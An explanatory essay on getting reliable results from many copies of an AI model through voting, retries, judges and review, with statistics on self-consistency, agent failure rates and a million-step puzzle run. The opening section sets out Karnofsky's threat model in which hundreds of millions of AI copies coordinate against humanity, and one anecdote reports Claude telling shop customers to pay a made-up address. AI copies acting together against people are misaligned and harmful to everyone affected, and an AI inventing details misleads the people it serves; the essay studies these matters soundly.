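# Getting reliable work from many unreliable AI copies: voting, verification and retries

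## The argument about numbers and the objection from unreliability

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run many copies of the model, or instances, at once, all with the same weights. A copy working alone makes mistakes, sometimes often, so engineers have found ways to combine copies so that their joint output is right more often than any one copy's. The copies can vote, try again until a test passes, submit their answers to an AI judge, or check one another's work. These methods are commonly used to get better results from chatbots and from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks step by step through software. They also matter to a dispute about how dangerous AI could become, because one argument about AI risk treats copies as a workforce, and a workforce that keeps making mistakes may be far less useful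 than its size suggests.

### Karnofsky's head count

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, meaning so much cleverer than people that it could outwit all of them. Many warnings about AI concern superintelligence, but in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he considers an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, but nothing more. Training such a system takes vastly more computation than running it, so when training ends, its developer already owns the hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

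Karnofsky took the figures, with some adjustment, from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation an AI that could transform the economy would need. If training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The training hardware could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same chips.

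The argument assumes that the copies would coordinate against humanity, leaving why they might do so to other essays, and that each copy can do about as much as a capable person. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) records a blunter version, in which Karnofsky says that the whole case for worry survives even if AI never becomes smarter than a human, because the copies could be "equally capable, and there could be more of them".

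A more recent estimate supports the second half of that sentence. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on the most capable current models. Their comparison with human workers counts only hours, and they note that the quality of the work varies, so the phrase "equally capable" is harder to support.

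### What the objection denies

People who use AI models at work know that the models' abilities are uneven in ways that are hard to guess. Ethan Mollick and co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" for this in 2023, and One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* describes it as a lasting source of confusion, because a model can be excellent at medical diagnosis and poor at a simple visual puzzle. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), notes that models from 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner also describes how the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small shop. Claude managed to stock it, set prices and deal with customers, but it also passed up an offer of $100 for $15 worth of drinks and sometimes told buyers to send money to a payment address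 it had made up.

Toner gives reasons to expect the unevenness to last. Training works best on tasks where a computer can easily tell success from failure, and a good deal of ordinary work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which official to phone when a form does not go through. Toner therefore doubts the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can take over a remote employee's job without any change to the workplace. Karnofsky assumes something close to such a worker. Toner still says that jagged AI could be very disruptive and could in the long run surpass people at most things. But making more copies of a model does not add skills that the model lacks. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates about 7 million, with the caveat that the figure holds only for tasks that AI can already do.

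Copies also make errors on tasks within their reach. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that an accuracy of 70% can describe two very different kinds of agent. One always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so an employer can give it the tasks it can do and leave the others to people. The other fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which Narayanan calls "pretty useless" for deployment. The agent benchmarks the Princeton group examined gave both kinds the same score.

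In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks: 165 assistant tasks that call for web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service cases. Accuracy rose steeply from the older models to the newer ones, but reliability rose only a little. They scored reliability by how consistent an agent was between runs, how well it tolerated faults and rewording, and how well its stated confidence matched its results. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, and a different software setup around the models might have given other results. Even so, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks is useful to somebody who checks its output, but may be unacceptable when it works alone.

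Karnofsky's arithmetic still holds under this objection, because it assumes a system that works as well as a person, and so as reliably. The objector denies that today's models are such a system, or that combining many copies that fall short can produce one.

### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, a researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy, has an answer to the second of those denials, though he was asked a different question. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked him at what point AI would contribute as much to AI research as an additional researcher, given how many different skills the job demands. Shulman expected that point to come while the systems were still much weaker than people, because AI is cheap enough to use in bulk. He expected "dumber AIs" to be "deployed thousands of times to equal one human worker".

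Shulman named several ways this could work. A language model can generate many responses to the same question and return the majority answer. A program can search more deeply with more computing power, as the Go-playing system AlphaGo did by examining more lines of play. AI can also write practice problems and automatic tests of the solutions, then learn from the results. Unlike voting and search, which get more out of an existing model, this last method changes the model.

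Shulman's claim is more modest than the phrase about thousands of copies may suggest. He says that numbers "partly" offset the weaknesses and that voting improves "some" performance. That is enough for his purpose, because he was asking whether AI could speed up research as much as doubling the human staff would. AI can do that despite plenty of weaknesses, as long as it does some parts of the work in very large quantities.

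Shulman's answer to the objection leaves a good deal open. The figure of "thousands" was an illustration that nobody had measured. It is also unclear whether to count brief calls or full-time copies. A thousand brief calls on small problems may use less hardware than one copy that runs all year, but if replacing one worker really took a thousand full-time copies, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would replace only 300,000 workers. Most importantly, Shulman did not say for which kinds of work larger numbers can make up for unreliability. If every copy gives the same wrong answer, for example, a majority vote among thousands of them returns that answer.

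The mathematician John von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) how to build a dependable computing machine from parts that fail at random. The simplest version runs the same computation on three lines and passes on the majority value. The part that takes the majority can also fail, so the output can never be more reliable than that part. Von Neumann got round this by replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires and restoring agreement within the bundle at every stage. The error of the whole machine can then be made as small as desired, provided that the parts fail rarely enough. For parts that take a majority of three inputs, the analysis puts the limit at a failure rate of one in six. The proof requires failures to be independent of one another, as does the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem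 about majority votes. Copies of a model are less independent than vacuum tubes, which burn out for separate reasons, because the copies share every weight and therefore every gap in what the model learned.

### Why copies of one model disagree

Copies with identical weights can give different answers because their text is generated partly at random. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different token near the start can change the rest of the answer. Agents diverge further, because an agent that opens a different file first has different information at the next step.

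Developers can turn most of this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Rabanser and colleagues did this for all the models that allow it, and the runs still differed. The remaining variation arises because the result of a long sum depends very slightly on the order in which the chips add the numbers, and that order can change with the load on the server. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that small changes in a task's phrasing or formatting can also flip a model from success to failure in ways that are hard to predict.

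An attempt, or sample, is one complete try at a task by one copy. The single-attempt success rate, *p*, is the chance that an attempt at a given task is correct. Researchers write its average over a benchmark as pass@1. Coverage, or pass@*k*, is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. All-runs success, or pass^*k*, is the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts are correct.

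Accurate figures for the same agent can support both the argument about numbers and the objection from unreliability, because the chance that at least one copy succeeds can be much higher than the chance that they all do. Suppose ten copies independently attempt a task, each with a success probability of *p* = 0.9. All ten fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so at least one success is almost certain. All ten succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, which is about 35%.

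A benchmark average hides one more thing, which is Narayanan's distinction again. Here are two agents with the same pass@1:

| Agent | Pass@1 | Coverage, 10 attempts | All-runs success, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, always fails on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Extra attempts help the first agent a great deal and the second not at all. Real agents fall somewhere between the two. Putting a benchmark average into the formula for a single task therefore overestimates coverage and underestimates all-runs success, unless all the tasks are equally hard for the model. Rabanser and colleagues capture the same contrast in their score for outcome consistency, which averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half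 the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

The first agent in the table makes random errors, which change from attempt to attempt. The second makes systematic errors, which recur in most attempts at the same task, whichever copy makes the attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits the total error of one fixed model on one task into bias, which persists, and variance, which changes with the random draws and the examples in the prompt. Variance can make up a large share of the total error even in a model that makes few errors overall. The split also depends on what one varies. A mistake that every copy makes under one wording of a task may disappear under another, in which case the seemingly systematic error was partly due to the wording.

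Repeated attempts can help even when the copies make a systematic error. If copies get a task right only once in fifty attempts, a hundred attempts will include at least one correct answer about 87% of the time. The wrong answers would outvote it, but a verifier could find it. A verifier, or check, is anything that accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, a suite of software tests, or another AI copy. Coverage therefore measures only whether the attempts include a correct one, and someone or something still has to pick it out before it is of any use.

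There are four main ways to get reliable work from unreliable copies. Voting returns the answer that most attempts share. Retrying continues until an attempt passes a check. In ranking, an AI judge scores the attempts and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In review, other copies read a piece of work and look for mistakes. How much reliability each method can add, and how many copies it needs, depend on what signal is used to tell right attempts from wrong ones and how often that signal is mistaken.

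## Taking a vote among answers

Voting is the simplest way to combine copies because nobody has to write a test or train a judge. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the standard version, called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The user prompts the model to write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. The software then samples several of these chains for the same question, with the temperature above zero so that they differ. Finally, a short program ignores the reasoning, extracts the answer from each chain (for instance, whatever follows the words "The answer is"), and returns the most common one.

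One question in the paper is how far apart a cyclist's two stops are on a 60-mile trip, if the first comes after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With the temperature at zero, Google's model PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled chain of reasoning, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. The method relies on correct lines of reasoning reaching the same answer, even by different routes, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

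With 40 chains per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten chains were enough for most of the gain. The same model improved less on a test of common sense, from 79.0% to 80.7%, and a much smaller model rose from 4.1% to only 7.3% on GSM8K. These models are long out of date, and GSM8K is now too easy to distinguish between newer ones, but the procedure has hardly changed.

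### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of *n* voters picks the right one with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* is odd there are no ties, and the majority is right whenever more than half of the voters are. The number of correct votes follows the binomial distribution, so the probability that the majority is right is

P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

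where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as voters are added. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Votes | Majority right, *p* = 0.6 | Majority right, *p* = 0.4 | Average on a test with half its questions of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
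| 11 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

The first column of results supports voting, because 101 mediocre voters are very accurate as a group. In the second column, each voter is wrong 60% of the time, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely, just as quickly as it makes a right majority more likely in the first. On the mixed test the two effects cancel exactly, and the average stays at 50% however many copies vote. Voting does make the results more consistent. One copy might pass or fail any question, while 101 copies almost always pass one half of the test and almost always fail the other. In Narayanan's terms, voting has turned an unpredictable agent into a predictable one, which an employer may well prefer, but it has not made the agent more accurate.

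The theorem requires independent voters, and it applies quite well to copies answering a single question, even though they share all their weights. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed a log in which a small model attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions. A problem's success rate barely moved between sessions, and the correlation estimated from those movements was about 0.0007. Repeated attempts at one problem therefore behave like tosses of the same weighted coin. The shared weights do harm by giving every copy the same chance of success. If one copy has a 40% chance on a question, so do all the others, whereas a human jury may include somebody who happens to know the answer.

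### How a minority of right answers can win

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half of the votes, because it only needs more votes than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Out of 101 votes, the right answer will get about 30 and each wrong answer about 10, so the right answer wins more than 99% of the time. But if the model still gives the right answer 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer will usually lose, and adding votes makes the loss more certain.

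A right answer that comes up in fewer than half of a model's attempts can win or lose the vote. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) gives the answer counts for 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B solved problem 13 in only 17 of 85 attempts, or 20%, but the right answer was still its most common one. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning solved problem 22 in 28% of its attempts, but a wrong answer was more common. It solved problem 30 in 30% of its attempts, and the right answer won the vote.

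Such wins can account for much of voting's success. In the log that Bay and Yearick studied, the right answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems but took more than half of the votes on only 20%. So a single copy usually fails on more than half of the problems that voting got right. Condorcet's two-answer case underestimates how well voting works on questions of this kind.

### The most common answer sets the ceiling

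Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that a copy gives answer *a* to a certain question. By the law of large numbers, the share of votes for each answer approaches *p*(*a*) as votes accumulate, so the winner settles on the answer with the largest *p*(*a*), which is the model's most common answer. The chance that the vote succeeds therefore tends to 1 if that answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy on a test converges to the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct.

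The number of votes needed to tell which of the two leading answers is more common grows roughly with one over the square of the gap between them, so a lead of 2 percentage points takes about a hundred times as many votes to establish as a lead of 20.

Komiyama and colleagues call the ceiling "best-of-∞". They estimated it for eleven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) by drawing at least 80 answers to every problem. The ceiling was above the accuracy of a single answer in all 35 combinations of model and test that they report, by anything from 0.3 to 23 percentage points. The results for three of the models show how much the gain varies:

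| Model | AIME 2025, one answer → ceiling | GPQA-Diamond, one answer → ceiling | MATH-500, one answer → ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% → 90.0% | 64.2% → 72.2% | 92.8% → 96.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% → 83.3% | 65.8% → 72.7% | 87.8% → 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% → 90.0% | 72.0% → 73.2% | 95.4% → 96.0% |

GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences on that test mean little. The models have at most 32 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best models of 2026, which could gain more or less from voting, but the argument for the ceiling applies to any model.

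Voting helps when a model's answers vary between attempts, but does little when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Qwen3 gained only 1.2 points from voting on GPQA-Diamond, because its most common answer was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. The test also has only four options per question, which makes wrong answers more likely to match.

Voting also failed on some AIME problems that the models could sometimes solve. GPT-OSS-20B solved 29 of the 30 problems at least once in 85 attempts at each, but its most common answer was right on only 27. Phi-4-reasoning also solved 29 at least once, in 160 attempts at each, but its most common answer was right on only 25. This difference between coverage and the accuracy of the answers a system returns is called the selection gap, and here it is two problems for the first model and four for the second. A system that could recognise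 a correct answer would close it. No method of selection could solve the remaining problem, number 15, because neither model gave the right answer, 735, in their 245 combined attempts. Both gave 147 most often, although different companies had trained them.

The gains from voting level off early. With GPT-OSS-20B, Komiyama and colleagues found that accuracy still rose between 10 and 100 votes, but that around 80 were usually enough to get fairly close to the ceiling. In Bay and Yearick's log, the tiny model Llama-3.2-1B was right about 27% of the time with one answer and levelled off at 45% by about 64 votes, while coverage climbed to 88% at 256 attempts. Bay and Yearick found the same gap between voting and coverage in logs released with the 2024 study *Large Language Monkeys*, which have up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B got 77% with one answer and levelled off at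 87% with voting, while its coverage reached 100%.

Voting was the first method on Shulman's list of ways to use thousands of "dumber AIs". This evidence suggests that dozens of copies per question are useful for voting, but thousands would be worth using only for the occasional question on which two answers are almost equally common.

### When more votes lower accuracy

More votes can also make voting less accurate. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed this with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. The model had to classify 500 factual claims, for instance as supported or as lacking evidence. As the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. Extra votes helped on one claim, where the model chose the right label 67% of the time, but hurt on another because it chose a particular wrong label 56% of the time and the right one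 only 34%.

It is less obvious why the total should rise before it falls. With two possible answers, Chen and colleagues show that going from *n* votes to *n* + 2 changes the accuracy on a question by a positive factor, which depends only on *n*, times

(2*p* − 1) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᴹ, where M = (*n* + 1)/2.

The first part determines the direction of the change, which is up if *p* is above one half and down if it is below. The second part determines how long the change continues. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, so the change continues much longer for questions with *p* near one half than for those with *p* near 0 or 1.

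On a test where half of the questions have *p* = 0.85 and half have *p* = 0.4, one vote gives an average accuracy of 62.5%. Three votes give 64.6%, because accuracy rises more on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones. By eleven votes, accuracy on the easy questions has almost stopped rising but is still falling on the hard ones, and the average is down to 62%. At 101 votes it is 51%, close to its limit of 50%. The best number of votes on this test is three or five. On a test where *p* is just above 0.5 for the easy questions and close to 0 for the hard ones, accuracy can instead fall first and recover later.

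An operator who knew the mixture could choose the best number of votes in advance, and Chen and colleagues show how to estimate it from a small sample of questions with known answers. Such declines seem to be the exception for newer models. Komiyama and colleagues say accuracy generally rises with the number of votes, and none of their 35 ceilings was below the accuracy of a single answer.

Voting is less dependable with very small models, the kind that run on a phone or laptop. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a vote among five answers with the single answer the model gives at temperature zero. They tested two models of at most a billion parameters, each at full precision and compressed, on 200 problems from each of two mathematics tests. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven of the eight comparisons and lowered it from 12.5%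 to 9.5% in the other.

In the eight comparisons behind these net figures, voting corrected a wrong answer on 4 to 12.5% of problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5%. The 1.5-point gain came from a comparison in which voting corrected 12% and spoiled 10.5%. In most of the spoiled cases, the winning answer had only one or two of the five votes, and in roughly half of them, the right answer was among the five but lost.

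The fall from 12.5% to 9.5% is six problems out of 200 in a single run, so luck played a large part in it. Yang and colleagues doubt that drawing more answers would fix the problem, but they tested only five votes. Extra votes would help only on problems where the right answer is the model's most common one but lost the vote by chance. The experiment does show that a handful of votes can be worse than none when a model's answers are very scattered.

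### The effective number of samples

Bay and Yearick derive a second limit from the same kind of data. It concerns how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's accuracy, though it is easy to mistake for a limit on voting. Interviewing five members of one household tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers, because people who live together tend to resemble one another. Attempts at the same question also resemble one another, because they share its difficulty.

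The strength of the resemblance is ρ, the correlation between the success of one attempt and the success of another at the same question, taken across the whole test. It is 0 if every question is equally hard for the model and 1 if the model always passes some questions and always fails the others. Let *s* be the average success rate. If *n* attempts were independent, the variance of the share that succeed would be *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, so the *n* attempts are worth only

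*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and goes no further. With ρ = 0.5, ten attempts per question are worth 1.8 and ten thousand are worth 2. Bay and Yearick measured values between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models on GSM8K and a harder mathematics test. At those values, ten thousand attempts at each of 100 questions estimate a model's average accuracy about as precisely as one attempt at each of 200 different questions. Anyone who wants to measure a model should therefore spend the money on more questions.

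The correlation comes almost entirely from differences in difficulty between questions and does not decide which answer wins on any of them, so it would be wrong to conclude that ten thousand copies cast only two effective votes. Two imaginary tests with two-answer questions show this. On the first, half of the questions have *p* = 0.9 and half have *p* = 0.6. Here ρ is 0.12, which caps the effective number at about 8, yet voting reaches 100% because *p* is above one half on every question. The second is the earlier test with *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.4. Its cap is higher, at 25, because ρ is only 0.04, but voting never gets beyond 50%.

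The same formula does give the effective number of voters when the voters are different models and ρ measures how much their mistakes overlap. Work on the effective size of a team of AI reviewers uses it this way.

### Refinements

Giving confident answers more weight did not improve on a plain vote when Wang and colleagues tried it in 2022. They weighted each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the text, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain vote. The model had assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so the weights barely helped to tell them apart. A later confidence measure, self-certainty, is based on how sharply the model favours some next tokens over others. Komiyama and colleagues used it to pick one answer out of five on the 2024 AIME. The chosen answer was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% for a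 plain vote and 79.2% for a random choice. Picking the most confident answer is cruder than weighting votes by confidence, but these results do not suggest that self-certainty adds much.

Stopping early works better, although it only reduces the number of copies needed and does not raise the maximum accuracy voting can reach. In the method of Komiyama and colleagues, the software draws answers one at a time. After each answer, it calculates how strongly the counts so far support the leading answer as the model's true most common one, leaving some probability for answers that have not yet appeared. It stops when the evidence passes a chosen threshold. This happens soon if the first few answers agree, so most of the computation goes to questions on which the copies disagree. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of 3 answers per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and an average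 of about 10 matched a fixed 100. Computation fell by a smaller proportion than the number of answers, because the easy problems on which the method stops early also have short answers.

Yang and colleagues trained a simple rule to decide whether to hold a vote, using the model's confidence in its first answer and features of the question such as its length. The rule skipped between 45 and 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of the accuracy, though the accuracy figure is uncertain because the models solved so few problems.

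Votes can also serve as a filter. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) discards rare answers and has a separately trained scoring model choose among the frequent ones. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, this method beat both plain voting and scoring alone. Its performance depends on how well the scorer recognises a correct answer that is common but not the most common.

Raising the ceiling itself requires changing how often each answer comes up, and mixing models does this. GPT-OSS-20B has a ceiling of 90% on the 2025 AIME. Komiyama and colleagues raised it to 93.3%, a gain of one problem out of thirty, by drawing 30% of the votes from Phi-4-reasoning, a weaker model that does better on problem 30. When they chose the weights on the 2024 problems and applied them to the 2025 problems, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 64% of 165 three-model combinations.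 In the other 36%, the best model would have done better alone.

Another idea is to vary the prompt so that the copies approach the question differently. Bay and Yearick recommend spreading the answers out in some such way, but they had not tested whether it raises the ceiling. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did test varied prompts. On a set of mathematics problems, varying the prompts with suggestions from a pool of four models raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, from 73% to 79% at 100 attempts. Varied prompts brought no consistent improvement when a vote chose the answer. A vote improves only if the right answer overtakes the leading wrong one, and spreading the answers more widely can just as easily take votes away from the right answer.

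### Answers that can be matched

Voting assumes that a program can tell when two copies have given the same answer. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but harder for mathematical expressions. One copy may write 1/2 and another 0.5, and a program that doesn't recognize these as equal will split the vote. Bay and Yearick left the voting results for one test out of their analysis because their program could not read mathematical expressions.

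Voting does not work directly on essays, plans or computer programs, because two good attempts at the same task may have hardly a line in common. Each attempt would then get one vote, and the count would not measure quality. Wang and colleagues noted that voting could in principle extend to open-ended text, given a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other. But two plans can share a goal and differ on the one step that matters, so comparing them requires understanding the work rather than just counting matching answers.

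## Voting at every step of a long task

Many long tasks consist of small steps with short, definite answers, so copies can vote on each step even when they could not vote on the finished work. Voting on each step also helps stop small errors from compounding, which is a main reason long tasks fail.

Suppose a task has *s* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability *p*ˢ. If *p* is 99%, it succeeds on 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and about 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks.

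Some critics apply the same formula to language models, counting each token as a step, and conclude that long texts must go wrong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from them. A programming agent, for example, can fix its mistake after seeing a test fail. We can only find out how closely real agents follow the formula by measuring them.

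### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compared the formula with data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and recorded how long each task takes a person. Ord proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

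The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. It predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For the best agent in the data, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fraction was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model fitted people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

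In early 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. If *T* is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2 to the power −(*t*/*T*)ᶜ. The failure rate is constant if the shape parameter *c* is 1 and falls over time if *c* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction that February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The formula gives these success rates:

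| Length of task, relative to *T* | Constant failure rate | *c* = 0.6 (typical agent) | *c* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better on long tasks than Ord first thought but worse on short ones, which shortens the tasks they can complete with high reliability. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about nine minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only up to about half a minute if *c* = 0.6. The half-minute figure is uncertain, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% limit about twenty times higher. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

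The failure rate may fall because some tasks are harder per minute than others, an explanation Ord raised in 2025. Even if the failure rate is constant within every task, averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the overall rate fall as tasks get longer, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. This explanation is simpler than agents settling into a task or repairing their mistakes.

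*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports a more direct test, in which researchers gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step fell as the steps accumulated, partly because models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are still in the text they are working from. Larger models could carry out more steps, but size alone did not remove this effect. One remedy is to give each step to a fresh copy that sees none of the earlier work.

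### One move per copy

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues combined this remedy with voting in a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

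In earlier experiments, leading models reliably wrote out whole solutions to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to five or six disks, but failed almost every time with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that the decline on a similar version of the puzzle fits a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning. Voting can remove random errors.

Each copy in MAKER makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. Several copies do this for the same move, and the software counts two answers as the same only if both the move and the position match. It keeps drawing answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the copies that make the next move. It also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong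 format, which the researchers call red-flagging, instead of trying to repair them, because a copy that rambles or breaks the format has often become confused about the puzzle as well.

The probability that the right answer wins has a simple formula if there is only one wrong answer to compete with. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

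*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

The whole task succeeds if the right answer wins at all *s* steps, which has probability

[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

With *p* = 0.99, the 20-disk puzzle gives these figures:

| Required lead *k* | Average votes per move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 107 | practically zero |
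| 3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Increasing the lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a task about 99 times longer needs a lead only one vote larger. A task of 100 million steps would need *k* = 5. In general, *k* must be about ln(*s*/ε) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable chance of failure. This is the paper's central theoretical result. Without voting, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps, but a lead that grows with the logarithm of that number is enough to keep it high.

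The copies have to vote often enough that they are likely to agree. If each copy got 99% of moves right and made 1,000 moves before a vote, fewer than one in 20,000 copies would get them all right. By the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues, the task would then take more than 10,000 times as much computation as it would with a vote after every move. Voting every ten moves would add only about 10%, provided that accuracy per move stayed the same.

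Splitting a task also helps because a single attempt no longer has to get every part right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares solving two subproblems together with solving them separately. If a copy has a 10% chance of solving each subproblem, ten attempts at the pair have about a 10% chance of including one that gets both right. Ten separate attempts at each subproblem have about a 42% chance of producing a right answer to both, although the system still has to identify those answers.

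### The million-move run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models made a wrong move. Small models did about as well as much more expensive ones trained to reason at length, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without such training, and calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect solution. A three-vote lead is enough for that only if the model gets fewer than about 0.4% of moves wrong, so the model was more accurate than the 99% assumed in the table.

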